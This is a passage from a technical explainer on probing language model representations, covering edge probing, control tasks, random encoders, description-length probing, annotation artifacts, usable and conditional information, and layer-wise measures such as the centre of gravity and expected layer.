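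*Retrieval Backward Attention without Additional Training* (2025) also uses the attention weights from the repeated text to pass information backwards between the vectors. This needs no training, but it doesn't suit edge probing, because the added step moves context into the span's vectors after the model has finished running.

Simply repeating the text could give edge probing a cleaner test than comparing GPT with BERT, because the model's vocabulary, training data and objective would stay the same. A researcher could train one probe on a span in the first copy and another on the same span in the second, then compare their scores. The first copy's vectors are the same as those from a single copy, since the attention mask keeps the second copy from affecting them.

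The difference would still include some benefit from processing the span and its left-hand context twice. To measure that benefit, the researcher could repeat only the text up to the end of the span. For the album sentence, the input would be "Paris Paris", and the second "Paris" would get the extra processing but no information from the later words. Subtracting the probe score for this shorter input from the score for the full second copy would estimate what the later words add. The estimate would be imperfect because "Paris Paris" is an odd input for a language model.

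## Whether the encoder, the probe or the dataset earns the score

The edge probing suite often gives a probe a great many labels to learn from, including more than two million for parts of speech. The probe could therefore learn part of the task itself instead of reading an answer that the encoder has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue more generally in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors preserve everything in the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough data could learn any task from them.

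A gain over the lexical baseline may still depend on what the probe learned from its training labels. The contextual vector for "Met" in "The Met is closing soon" may score higher only because it holds a faint copy of "the", and the probe has learned from those labels alone that a word after "the" is usually a noun. The gain would show that context had reached the vector, but it would not be evidence that pretraining had taught the encoder anything about nouns.

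### Encoders with random weights

To separate the effect of ELMo's architecture from that of its training, Tenney and colleagues replaced all the weights above the lexical layer with random matrices and trained the usual probe on the result. This random encoder clearly beat the lexical baseline, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of full ELMo's improvement over that baseline. Since that improvement averages 9.1 points, the random weights contributed at most about 2.7.

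It may seem odd that an untrained network can contribute anything. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified recurrent network, which computes its state at word t as

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the embedding of the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word, and W and U are matrices of fixed random numbers. (An LSTM adds gates that control how much of the old state to keep.) When the network reads "the Met", U scrambles the state left by "the", and the result is added to the transformed embedding of "Met". The scrambling has no linguistic meaning, but it is consistent, so "the" leaves much the same trace each time, and "we" leaves a different one. With enough examples, a probe can learn that "met" is a noun when it follows the first trace and a verb when it follows the second.

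The random matrices in Tenney and colleagues' encoder were also orthonormal. A square orthonormal matrix preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so it loses little information. But each new word still adds to the state, which makes earlier words harder to recover. This is consistent with the random encoder's steep decline on distant dependencies.

Zhang and Bowman (*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, 2018) had already found that the random encoder's success depends on how much labeled data the probe is trained on. They compared an untrained LSTM with random embeddings to a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The classifiers predicted parts of speech and supertags, which are 1,327 labels that describe in detail how a word combines with the words around it. The baseline gives every word its most frequent tag in the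 training data. The table shows accuracy for the untrained network's first layer and the trained model's best layer.

| Task | Share of labelled sentences | Most frequent tag | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
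| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, the untrained network is only 3.1 points behind on parts of speech. With 1% of them, it is 20.3 points behind and does worse than the baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a classifier with many labels identifies the neighbouring words from the untrained state and memorises which tags go with which combinations of words. They tested this by training classifiers to name a neighbouring word from a single state, and the untrained LSTM did better than every trained one. The trained models' vectors gave better tags even though neighbouring words were harder to recover from them, which suggests that training had added something more useful for tagging than the identities of those words.

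Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that any comparison with a random encoder can establish this. A trained encoder may just compress the context better, or preserve different parts of it, and the probe could still be working from the identities of nearby words. That is possible, but the word-identity results make it less likely for these LSTMs. A vector could lose a neighbouring word's identity and keep roughly what sort of word it was, but an encoder that produces such vectors already partly encodes part of speech.

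### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang left the encoder alone and changed the labels. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps in every sentence. For parts of speech, "lawyer" might always count as a preposition and "the" always as a past-tense verb. Linguistic knowledge in the vectors is no help here. The probe has to recognise the word and memorise its label. They define a probe's selectivity as

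selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results for part-of-speech probes on ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units to the linear probe raises its accuracy by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on memorising random labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual probes, with hundreds of hidden units or more, are needlessly large. Using fewer units, fewer training sentences or a penalty on large weights could raise selectivity. Dropout, the most popular remedy, randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

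Large probes did help on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on. In the control version, each vocabulary item always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, while a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0 and 82.4. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may prefer the larger probe here, because the simpler one seems unable to extract some information about syntax.

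Selectivity also changes with the vectors, even when the probe stays the same. A linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly on an untrained LSTM above ELMo's lexical layer and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. Hewitt and Liang reasonably infer that the probe on ELMo's second layer relies less on recognising individual words. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a word can be recognised from its vector, as well as on how much the probe can memorise.

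*Probing via Prompting* (2022) queries the language model through a prompt instead of adding a separate classifier. It reports that this method reached 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that control accuracy cannot be attributed to the probe alone.

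A more basic criticism comes from Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to punish memory, which people need in order to learn words. They also reject the choice between a vector that encodes the structure and a probe that has learned the task, since a probe can learn the task only if the vectors carry information about the labels. That is right about information in principle, but says little about how easily a probe can extract it, which they leave to future work. (The idea of usable information makes that distinction precise.)

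The main problem with using control tasks to study context is that their labels depend only on the word itself. A high score on a control task shows that the probe can memorise a label for a word such as "Disney", which it could also do with the lexical baseline. It does not show whether the probe could memorise that "met" is a noun when it follows "the". Kunz and Kuhlmann call control tasks a weak test for this reason. A control task that gave a random label to each pair of adjacent words would be closer to what edge probing needs.

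Researchers adapt control tasks in this way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on vectors from the reasoning of Llama and Qwen models to predict whether patching a vector into a model will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every vector at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform this second control. The original control task is still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes.

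### Measuring the effort in bits

Training a probe with less data or fewer hidden units can reveal a difference that is hidden when a full-size probe is trained on all the data, but researchers have to choose how far to cut. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid this choice by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The easier the labels are to learn from the vectors, the shorter the message can be.

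Imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, while Bob has only the vectors. In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a probe, its starting weights and a training procedure, so that the same data will give them identical probes.
2. Alice sends the first block without using a probe. If there are K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction is almost free and a surprise is expensive.
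4. They train again on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

If the first block contains t₁ labels, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where the sum covers all later labels yᵢ with their vectors xᵢ, and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

For example, 32 words, each a noun or a verb, might be sent in blocks of 4, 4, 8 and 16. The table gives the probability the probe assigns to each correct label, which for simplicity is the same throughout a block.

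| Labels | Encoder A, probability | Encoder A, bits | Encoder B, probability | Encoder B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | no probe yet | 4.0 | no probe yet | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 4.1 |
| 17–32 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 7.1 | | 13.3 |

The probes end up equally good, so accuracy on the last block would not distinguish the encoders. But the probe on encoder B needed more examples to become that good, so its message is almost twice as long. Sending the labels without a probe would take 32 bits.

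Voita and Titov trained probes on eleven increasingly large portions of each dataset, from 0.1% to 100%. They also tried a variational code, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the code length, and got similar results. On ELMo's lexical layer, their probe scored higher on the random labels of the part-of-speech control task (96.3) than on real parts of speech (93.7), yet the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. They repeated the comparison with ten sizes of probe. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of the sizes, but the real labels had the shorter code for all ten.

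They then applied the online code to seven edge probing tasks, comparing ELMo's lexical layer with the first contextual layer of trained ELMo and of an ELMo with random upper weights:

| Task | Accuracy: lexical | Random | Trained | Kilobits: lexical | Random | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
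| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

Trained ELMo has the shortest code on every task. Code length often distinguishes it from random ELMo much more clearly than accuracy does. On parts of speech, the two differ by 2.1 points in accuracy, but random ELMo's code is 50% longer.

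Voita and Titov say that random ELMo gains at most half as much from context as trained ELMo does. For the online code, that is true of compression ratios (the length without a probe divided by the length with one) but not of the number of bits saved. Random ELMo saves 62% as many bits as trained ELMo on parts of speech, 68% on dependencies and 58% on relations, but only 12% on constituents and 9% on semantic roles. On coreference, its code is longer than the lexical layer's.

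The gains in accuracy follow much the same pattern, so description length leads to much the same conclusions as subtracting the lexical baseline. Random ELMo does well on tasks where the identity of a nearby word or a key word often determines the label. Constituents are harder to explain, because a convolution over two neighbours on each side matched full ELMo on that task. One possible explanation is that the convolution learns from the labels how to combine the neighbours, while a random LSTM mixes them in a fixed, arbitrary way.

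Across the seven tasks combined, random ELMo achieves about half of trained ELMo's gain in accuracy. Tenney and colleagues report that it achieves less than 30% of the gain in F1. The studies use different measures and tasks, and they differ in whether the probe reads one layer or a mixture, so they give only a rough estimate of the share that training contributes.

The online code also has a weakness, because how fast a probe learns depends on more than how well a vector encodes the label. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained small probes on dependency labels using BERT's embeddings and its sixth layer. The sixth layer worked better with plenty of data, but the embeddings worked better with up to 1,024 examples. They suggest that the probe first learns easy cases, such as the label for "the", and that these words are easiest to recognise in the embeddings.

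The size of the vector also matters. A probe on ELMo's lexical vector joined to a copy of itself, which adds no information, learned faster and stayed ahead of the probe on ELMo's first contextual layer until about 2,000 examples. With all the data, the contextual layer scored about 13 points higher. A slow start hardly affects the total code length for two million part-of-speech labels, but it could affect the result for relations, where Voita and Titov had only 6,851 training examples.

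### Spans that repeat

Part of the score can also come from the dataset. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra searched 17 datasets, including those of the edge probing suite, for test items that a probe could answer from memory. These are items whose span, or pair of spans, also occurs in the training data with only one label. If "Disney" is always an organization in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the test without any context. A correct answer on such an item is therefore no evidence that the encoder put context into the vector.

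They estimate that lookup could solve 45% of the constituent items in OntoNotes and 98.1% of the part-of-speech items. The part-of-speech figure is hard to believe. They give 97.1% for parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, where Zhang and Bowman's most-frequent-tag baseline was only 89.9% accurate. That baseline treats every word outside a 50,000-word vocabulary as the same unknown word, which may explain part of the difference, but common words like "that" also have several parts of speech. The figures look more like the share of test words that occur in the training data, whether with one label or several.

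Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the items that could be solved by lookup and compared BERT with a randomly initialised BERT on the rest. The table gives accuracy for their probe with one hidden layer. The scores before filtering are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

| Task | BERT before | Random before | BERT after | Random after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 97.3 | 79.9 | 83.0 | 28.0 |
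| Entities (OntoNotes) | 89.3 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 38.5 |
| Dependency label (Web Treebank) | 86.4 | 58.1 | 80.6 | 42.4 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 84.6 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Relations (SemEval) | 65.5 | 26.1 | 65.0 | 26.0 |
| Whether a dependency exists (Web Treebank) | 83.7 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 72.7 |

The gap between trained and random encoders grows from 17 points to 55 on parts of speech, and from 30 to 46 on entities. Random encoders evidently depend more on repeated spans than trained ones do. The gap barely changes on relations, since few pairs repeat. It remains small for predicting whether a dependency exists, probably because a probe on any encoder can learn from hundreds of thousands of training pairs which words rarely attach to each other.

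Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that these repeated items explain why random encoders had seemed nearly as good as trained ones. Their own scores do not support this well, because random BERT was already far behind before they removed the repeats. On the Penn Treebank it tagged about 83% of words correctly, compared with 93.8% for Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM and about 90% for that network's random embeddings alone. An untrained transformer therefore seems to be a much weaker baseline than an untrained LSTM. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) also reports considerably lower accuracy for untrained BERT than for the trained model. To find out whether repeated spans explain random ELMo's strong results, someone would have to remove them and test random ELMo again.

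It is also unclear how much of the gap after filtering comes from context. Random BERT has random embeddings, whereas the random versions of ELMo kept their trained lexical layer. If a test word never occurs in the probe's training data, BERT's embedding may still mark it as a noun because the word appeared in pretraining, while a random embedding carries no such information. A lexical baseline on the filtered items would separate word knowledge from the effect of context, but the study does not include one. If the part-of-speech filter really removed nearly every word seen in training, it also removed ambiguous words like "met", which are the hardest to label without context.

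Their probe also differs from the original in that it reads only the top layer and averages the vectors within each span. For tasks on pairs of spans, it then averages the two span vectors into one, whereas Tenney and colleagues concatenated them. The average does not record which span came first, although the relation labels depend on that order. For example, pressure causing a burst and a burst causing pressure have different labels. The probe can tell them apart only if the contextual vectors encode the difference, so these scores may be lower than the original probe's would be.

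In the OntoNotes coreference test set, 78.3% of pairs do not corefer, so a probe that always answered "no" would be 78.3% accurate. On a version balanced to remove this advantage, BERT scored 85.9 and random BERT 73.1. The original suite mostly avoids this problem by scoring only the F1 of the "true" label.

From the filtered results, Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that description length may be unnecessary, since ordinary accuracy now separates trained from random encoders. They add a theoretical argument. For a simple probe with p parameters and a large number n of examples, the cost of describing the probe is approximately

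(p / 2) log n

The formula gives the same description length for the probe with both encoders if the probe and the dataset are the same. Only the fit to the labels would then differ, and an ordinary probe already measures that. However, the formula is an approximation for large datasets, and the online code measures how quickly a probe learns before it has seen all the data. Voita and Titov also measured the probe's description length and found it several times larger for random labels than for real ones, with the same vectors and starting architecture.

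Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their claim to datasets with many examples and say it is not a general criticism of description length. They warn against extending their findings to datasets they did not study, and they offer no automatic way to remove the biases. Their argument is therefore weak for the smallest datasets in the suite, such as Winograd coreference.

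## What it means for a vector to add information to the words

An encoder computes its vectors from the sentence and from weights that stay fixed while the probe learns, so the vectors contain no information about a label that the sentence doesn't already contain. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues use this to object to probing in general. They argue that it makes little sense to search the vectors for syntax if they hold no more of it than the sentence does.

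### The data-processing inequality

The objection rests on Shannon's measure of information. The entropy H(Y) of a label Y is the average of −log₂ p over the labels, where p is the true probability of each one. It is the average number of bits needed to send a label. The mutual information between Y and a sentence S is the number of bits that having the sentence saves:

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

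Under the data-processing inequality, a computation on S can keep the information about Y or lose some of it, but can never add any. For any function f,

I(Y; f(S)) ≤ I(Y; S)

An encoder is such a function, and Pimentel and colleagues argue that for an encoder the two sides are equal. They assume that no two tokens in any two sentences get exactly the same vector. Each vector then identifies its sentence, so an unlimited lookup table could recover the sentence from the vector, and the encoder has lost no information.

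Later work supports this assumption for left-to-right transformers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that two different texts almost surely produce different vectors at their last token. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical in any model they tested.

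The proof also covers models with random starting weights, so mutual information cannot distinguish a trained transformer from an untrained one. Probes do far better on trained BERT than on BERT with random weights, so mutual information is a poor measure of what training has achieved.

### What changes when the probe reads only a span

An edge probe never receives the whole sentence. Let W be the words inside the marked spans, R the encoder's vectors for those words, and S the whole sentence with the spans marked. In "The Met is closing soon", W is only "met", but R can carry traces of "the" and "is". Both W and R are functions of S, so

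I(Y; W) ≤ I(Y; W, R) ≤ I(Y; S)

The vectors can hold more about the label than the span's own words do, though never more than the whole sentence does. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the extra information comes from words that the encoder read and the probe did not. (In a left-to-right model, the upper limit is the text up to the end of the last span.)

Edge probing tries to measure what the vectors add to the span's words:

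I(label; span vectors | span words) = I(Y; R | W) = H(Y | W) − H(Y | W, R)

The contextual gain is a rough estimate of this quantity, in points of F1 instead of bits.

Pimentel and colleagues' objection applies here too. If R identifies the whole sentence, then having R is as good as having S, and

I(Y; R | W) = I(Y; S | W)

The right-hand side does not depend on the encoder. It measures how much the rest of a sentence reveals about the label in the language as a whole. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the vectors. That follows for a perfect probe, but their own experiments show that real probes are far from perfect.

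Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. Their baseline was fastText, which has a separate set of static word vectors for each language. On parts of speech, BERT's gain over fastText ranged from 0.27 bits in Korean to −0.13 in Turkish, and was positive in only five languages. The true gain can't be negative, so the probes must have failed to extract information that was there. The researchers attribute this to limited training data.

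On dependency labels, BERT gained information over fastText in every language, by at most 12% of the label's total entropy. This percentage understates the contribution of context, because the word itself removes most of that entropy. In English, the total was 4.48 bits. The probe on fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and the probe on BERT left 0.45, so BERT's vectors removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained after the words were known.

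### Information that a limited classifier can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to whoever has to use it. They first choose a family V of classifiers, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is then the average cost for the best classifier f in that family:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

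Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label y when it receives x. Usable information is the drop in this cost compared with receiving nothing:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V is a smaller family, processing the input can increase the quantity. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted and decrypted texts have the same mutual information with the message's topic, since unlimited computation could break the code. But a realistic classifier can predict the topic only from the decrypted text, so decryption creates usable information.

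The same thing can happen inside an encoder. The noun before the verb names the one who acts in "The lawyer questioned the judge", but the noun after the verb does in "The lawyer was questioned by the judge". Suppose a vector holds two numbers, one for whether the noun comes before the verb and one for whether the verb is passive, and all four combinations are equally common. Together the numbers determine whether the noun names the one who acts, so the mutual information is 1 bit. However, neither number helps on its own, and a linear probe can only add up their separate effects. Its best strategy is to give each answer a probability of 50%, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer combines the two numbers into one that encodes the answer, the usable information rises to 1 bit and the mutual information stays the same.

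As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. (Usable information is not the only measure for observers with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes another, intended to capture the structure that such an observer can learn from data.)

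### A gain in bits

Suppose a probe that receives only the embedding of "met" gives noun and verb a probability of 0.5 each. Its log loss on the correct label is then −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If the contextual vector raises the probability of the correct label to 0.9, the loss falls to −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, a gain of 0.85 bits.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) calls this gain for a single example pointwise V-information, and notes that it can be negative even though the average over all examples cannot. If the vector lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.1 in another sentence, the log loss there is 3.32 bits and the gain is −2.32 bits. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in nine sentences out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth has an average log loss of 0.47 bits, so its average gain is 0.53 bits.

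Bits also measure the probe's confidence, which accuracy and F1 do not. A vector that raises the probability of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.95 saves 0.66 bits but leaves accuracy and F1 unchanged, because the probe's most likely answer was already right.

### Conditional probing

The contextual gain is a separate gain, the difference between one probe's score on the contextual vector R and another's on the baseline B:

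separate gain = score(R) − score(B)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out a problem with this in *Conditional probing* (2021). A vector might record the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, such as "met" as a noun. Most words are used as their usual part of speech, so this vector would score worse than the embedding, and the separate gain would be negative even though the vector contains exactly the information the embedding lacks.

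Their solution is to give the probe the baseline in both cases:

conditional gain = score([B ; R]) − score([B ; 0])

The semicolon joins two vectors, and 0 is a vector of zeros filling the empty place. The contextual vector now needs to supply only what the embedding lacks. If the score is the negative of the average loss in bits, the result estimates I_V(R → Y | B), the usable counterpart of I(Y; R | W).

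The conditional gain exceeds the separate gain by score([B ; R]) − score(R), the improvement from adding the embedding B to the contextual vector R. With an unlimited classifier and unique vectors, this difference is zero because R already identifies the word. With a limited classifier, the difference measures how much of the embedding's information has become hard for the classifier to extract from R.

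Tenney and colleagues had already used a form of conditional probing in one of their setups. They concatenated BERT's or GPT's embedding with its top layer and subtracted the score of the lexical baseline, so the probes on both sides of the subtraction had the embedding. Scalar mixing also includes the embedding, but only as one term in a sum. The choice between conditional probing and simply subtracting a baseline matters most when a probe is given a single layer.

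The conditional gain, like the separate gain, rises even when a layer only combines the span's own words better, so a rise alone does not prove that information came from outside the span.

### Part of speech in the deeper layers

Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer of ELMo and of RoBERTa, a 12-layer successor to BERT. Earlier studies had found that part-of-speech information is most readable in lower layers and fades towards the top. The table compares RoBERTa's fourth layer, where the separate gain for parts of speech is highest, with its last layer. The gains are in bits, calculated from the paper's reported losses.

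| Property | Separate, layer 4 | Separate, layer 12 | Conditional, layer 4 | Conditional, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Dependency label | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.206 |

For parts of speech, the separate gain falls by 20% between the two layers, while the conditional gain falls by only 3%. Most of the usable information lost between the layers was therefore already available in the embedding, and what the layers added remains usable through the top layer. The effect on accuracy is small. The probe on a single layer falls from 97.6% to 96.9%, and the probe that also has the embedding falls from 97.7% to 97.5%.

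Conditioning on the embedding reduces the decline less for dependency labels and hardly at all for entities. ELMo has a similar pattern on parts of speech, where the separate gain falls from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between its two contextual layers and the conditional gain falls from 0.22 to 0.20.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, repeated the comparison on BERT models for seven languages, with accuracy as the metric. For words with their most frequent tag, the separate gain peaked at layer 3.6 on average and the conditional gain at layer 7.3. For words with a less frequent tag, the gains peaked at layers 6.1 and 7.6 on average, respectively. Kunz and Kuhlmann also developed a version that compares each layer with the one before it.

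These results confirm that the conditional gain peaks deeper, but they cast doubt on the explanation that the upper layers mainly preserve the tags that a word's identity cannot predict. If that were the reason, the conditional gain should peak later for less frequent tags, but in four of the seven models it peaked earlier. The probes had only 1,000 training sentences per language, though, so they may not have learned the usual tags of many words from the embeddings, which would make the contrast harder to detect.

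### Classifiers, training data and the available context

A gain in usable information depends on the chosen family of classifiers. In the example of the lawyer and the judge, a linear probe finds 0 bits in the earlier layer and 1 bit in the later one. A small nonlinear probe could combine the two numbers itself, so it would find 1 bit in both layers and no gain. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the encoder stores a property, and say that researchers should choose the family for reasons outside the theory. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) recommends a probe that copies the part of the model that would read the vector, because such a probe measures what that part could use.

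The amount of training data also matters, because usable information is defined by the best classifier in the family, which a probe can only approximate from examples. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error. The bound grows with the complexity of the family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Conditional probing doubles the length of the probe's input when both vectors have the same size, which makes overfitting more likely on small datasets.

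In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) define information as what a learner can extract after seeing N examples. They concede that the 2020 analysis covered only the limiting case of unlimited data, in which pretrained vectors have no purpose. When examples were scarce, probes for English dependency labels overfitted and predicted worse with contextual vectors from BERT and two related models than with no vector at all. FastText vectors helped even then. With more data, the contextual vectors also helped. Contextual vectors could likewise make predictions worse on the smallest edge probing datasets, such as Winograd coreference.

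Even with a fixed classifier and plenty of data, the gain depends on how much the context reveals. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested small transformers that estimate an effect by combining the results of several studies. On a new kind of data, the conditional gain in the share of variance explained for one quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The most that a linear probe could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The vectors supplied about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the drop did not mean that they had failed.

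The same ratio for edge probing would be

share of available context = I_V(R → Y | B) / I_V(S → Y | B)

Tenney and colleagues' relative reduction in error resembles this ratio, but it is calculated as if a perfect score were possible. If a sentence leaves a label ambiguous, or the annotators made mistakes, no encoder could score 100. Estimating the real limit would require a strong classifier that uses the full sentence, and any weakness in that classifier would make the encoder look better than it is.

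## Estimating at which layer a label becomes readable

A contextual gain shows that BERT's layers added something useful to a span's vectors, but not which layers did. Tenney, Das and Pavlick tried to find out with two measures. One uses the weights a probe learns to give each layer when it can read all of them. The other tracks how much the probe's score improves as it gets one more layer at a time.

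### The centre of gravity

Scalar mixing produces the first measure as a by-product, in the form of the layer weights w₀ to w_N that the probe learns for each task. Tenney, Das and Pavlick interpret a higher weight as evidence that a layer contains more information about the task. They summarise the weights by their centre of gravity, which is the average layer number:

centre of gravity = Σₗ ℓ wₗ, for ℓ = 0 to N

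Suppose a toy model has three layers above its embeddings, and the probe learns the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The centre of gravity is then

0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.0

An average says nothing about spread. Weights of 0.25 on every layer have a centre of 1.5, and so do weights of 0.5 on layers 1 and 2 alone. The paper therefore also reports how far the weights are from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

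K = Σₗ wₗ log₂ [(N + 1) wₗ]

This is 0 when the weights are even and, in the toy model, 2 bits when one layer has all the weight. The toy model's weights give only 0.15 bits, so they are close to even.

A layer's weight also depends on the length of its vectors, not only on the information they carry. The mixture multiplies each layer's vector by that layer's weight, so a layer with short vectors needs a larger weight to contribute as much. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) found that the embeddings of XLNet, one of BERT's successors, are much shorter than the vectors in its other layers, and argues that this explains the large weight that probes give them. BERT's vectors are of similar length in every layer, so vector length should affect its weights less.

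Redundancy between layers is harder to rule out. If layers 2 and 3 held identical vectors, the probe could divide their combined weight between them in any way without changing its predictions. If layers 0 and 1 had weights of 0.1 and 0.2, leaving 0.7 for layers 2 and 3, the centre of gravity could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3. Neighbouring layers in a real model are not identical, but they can be similar enough for chance to affect how the weight is split between them.

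Evidence on the stability of the weights is mixed. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trained probes with scalar mixing to estimate how confident a language model should be in its answers. The weights varied more between random seeds than between training languages, and fixed, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones. However, the learned weights correlated with how much performance changed when the researchers altered individual layers. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found much the same weights on two Dutch corpora from different genres, for both parts of speech and dependencies. The weights therefore carry some information about the layers, but small differences between two centres of gravity are not very reliable.

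### Cumulative scoring and the expected layer

The second measure requires a separate probe for every depth. The first probe reads only the embeddings, the next reads a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on until the last probe reads the whole model. If F1(ℓ) is the score of the probe that reads layers 0 to ℓ, the improvement from layer ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = F1(ℓ) − F1(ℓ − 1)

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements:

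expected layer = Σₗ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σₗ Δ(ℓ), for ℓ = 1 to N

Suppose the probes on the toy model score 70, 80, 86 and 88. The improvements are 10, 6 and 2, so the expected layer is

(1 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 + 6 + 2) = 28 / 18 ≈ 1.6

The denominator is the last score minus the first, 88 − 70. This is the contextual gain, because the first probe is the lexical baseline. The expected layer measures how deep in the network the probe obtains this gain, but not how large the gain is. Scores of 97.0, 97.5, 97.8 and 97.9 would give the same expected layer.

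Tenney, Das and Pavlick describe the result as roughly the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly, excluding examples it gets right from the embeddings and those it never gets right. Under this interpretation, 10 of every 100 examples in the toy model would become correct at layer 1, 6 at layer 2 and 2 at layer 3. But real predictions can also change from right to wrong, so a 10-point improvement might combine 12 points of new correct answers with 2 points of new mistakes.

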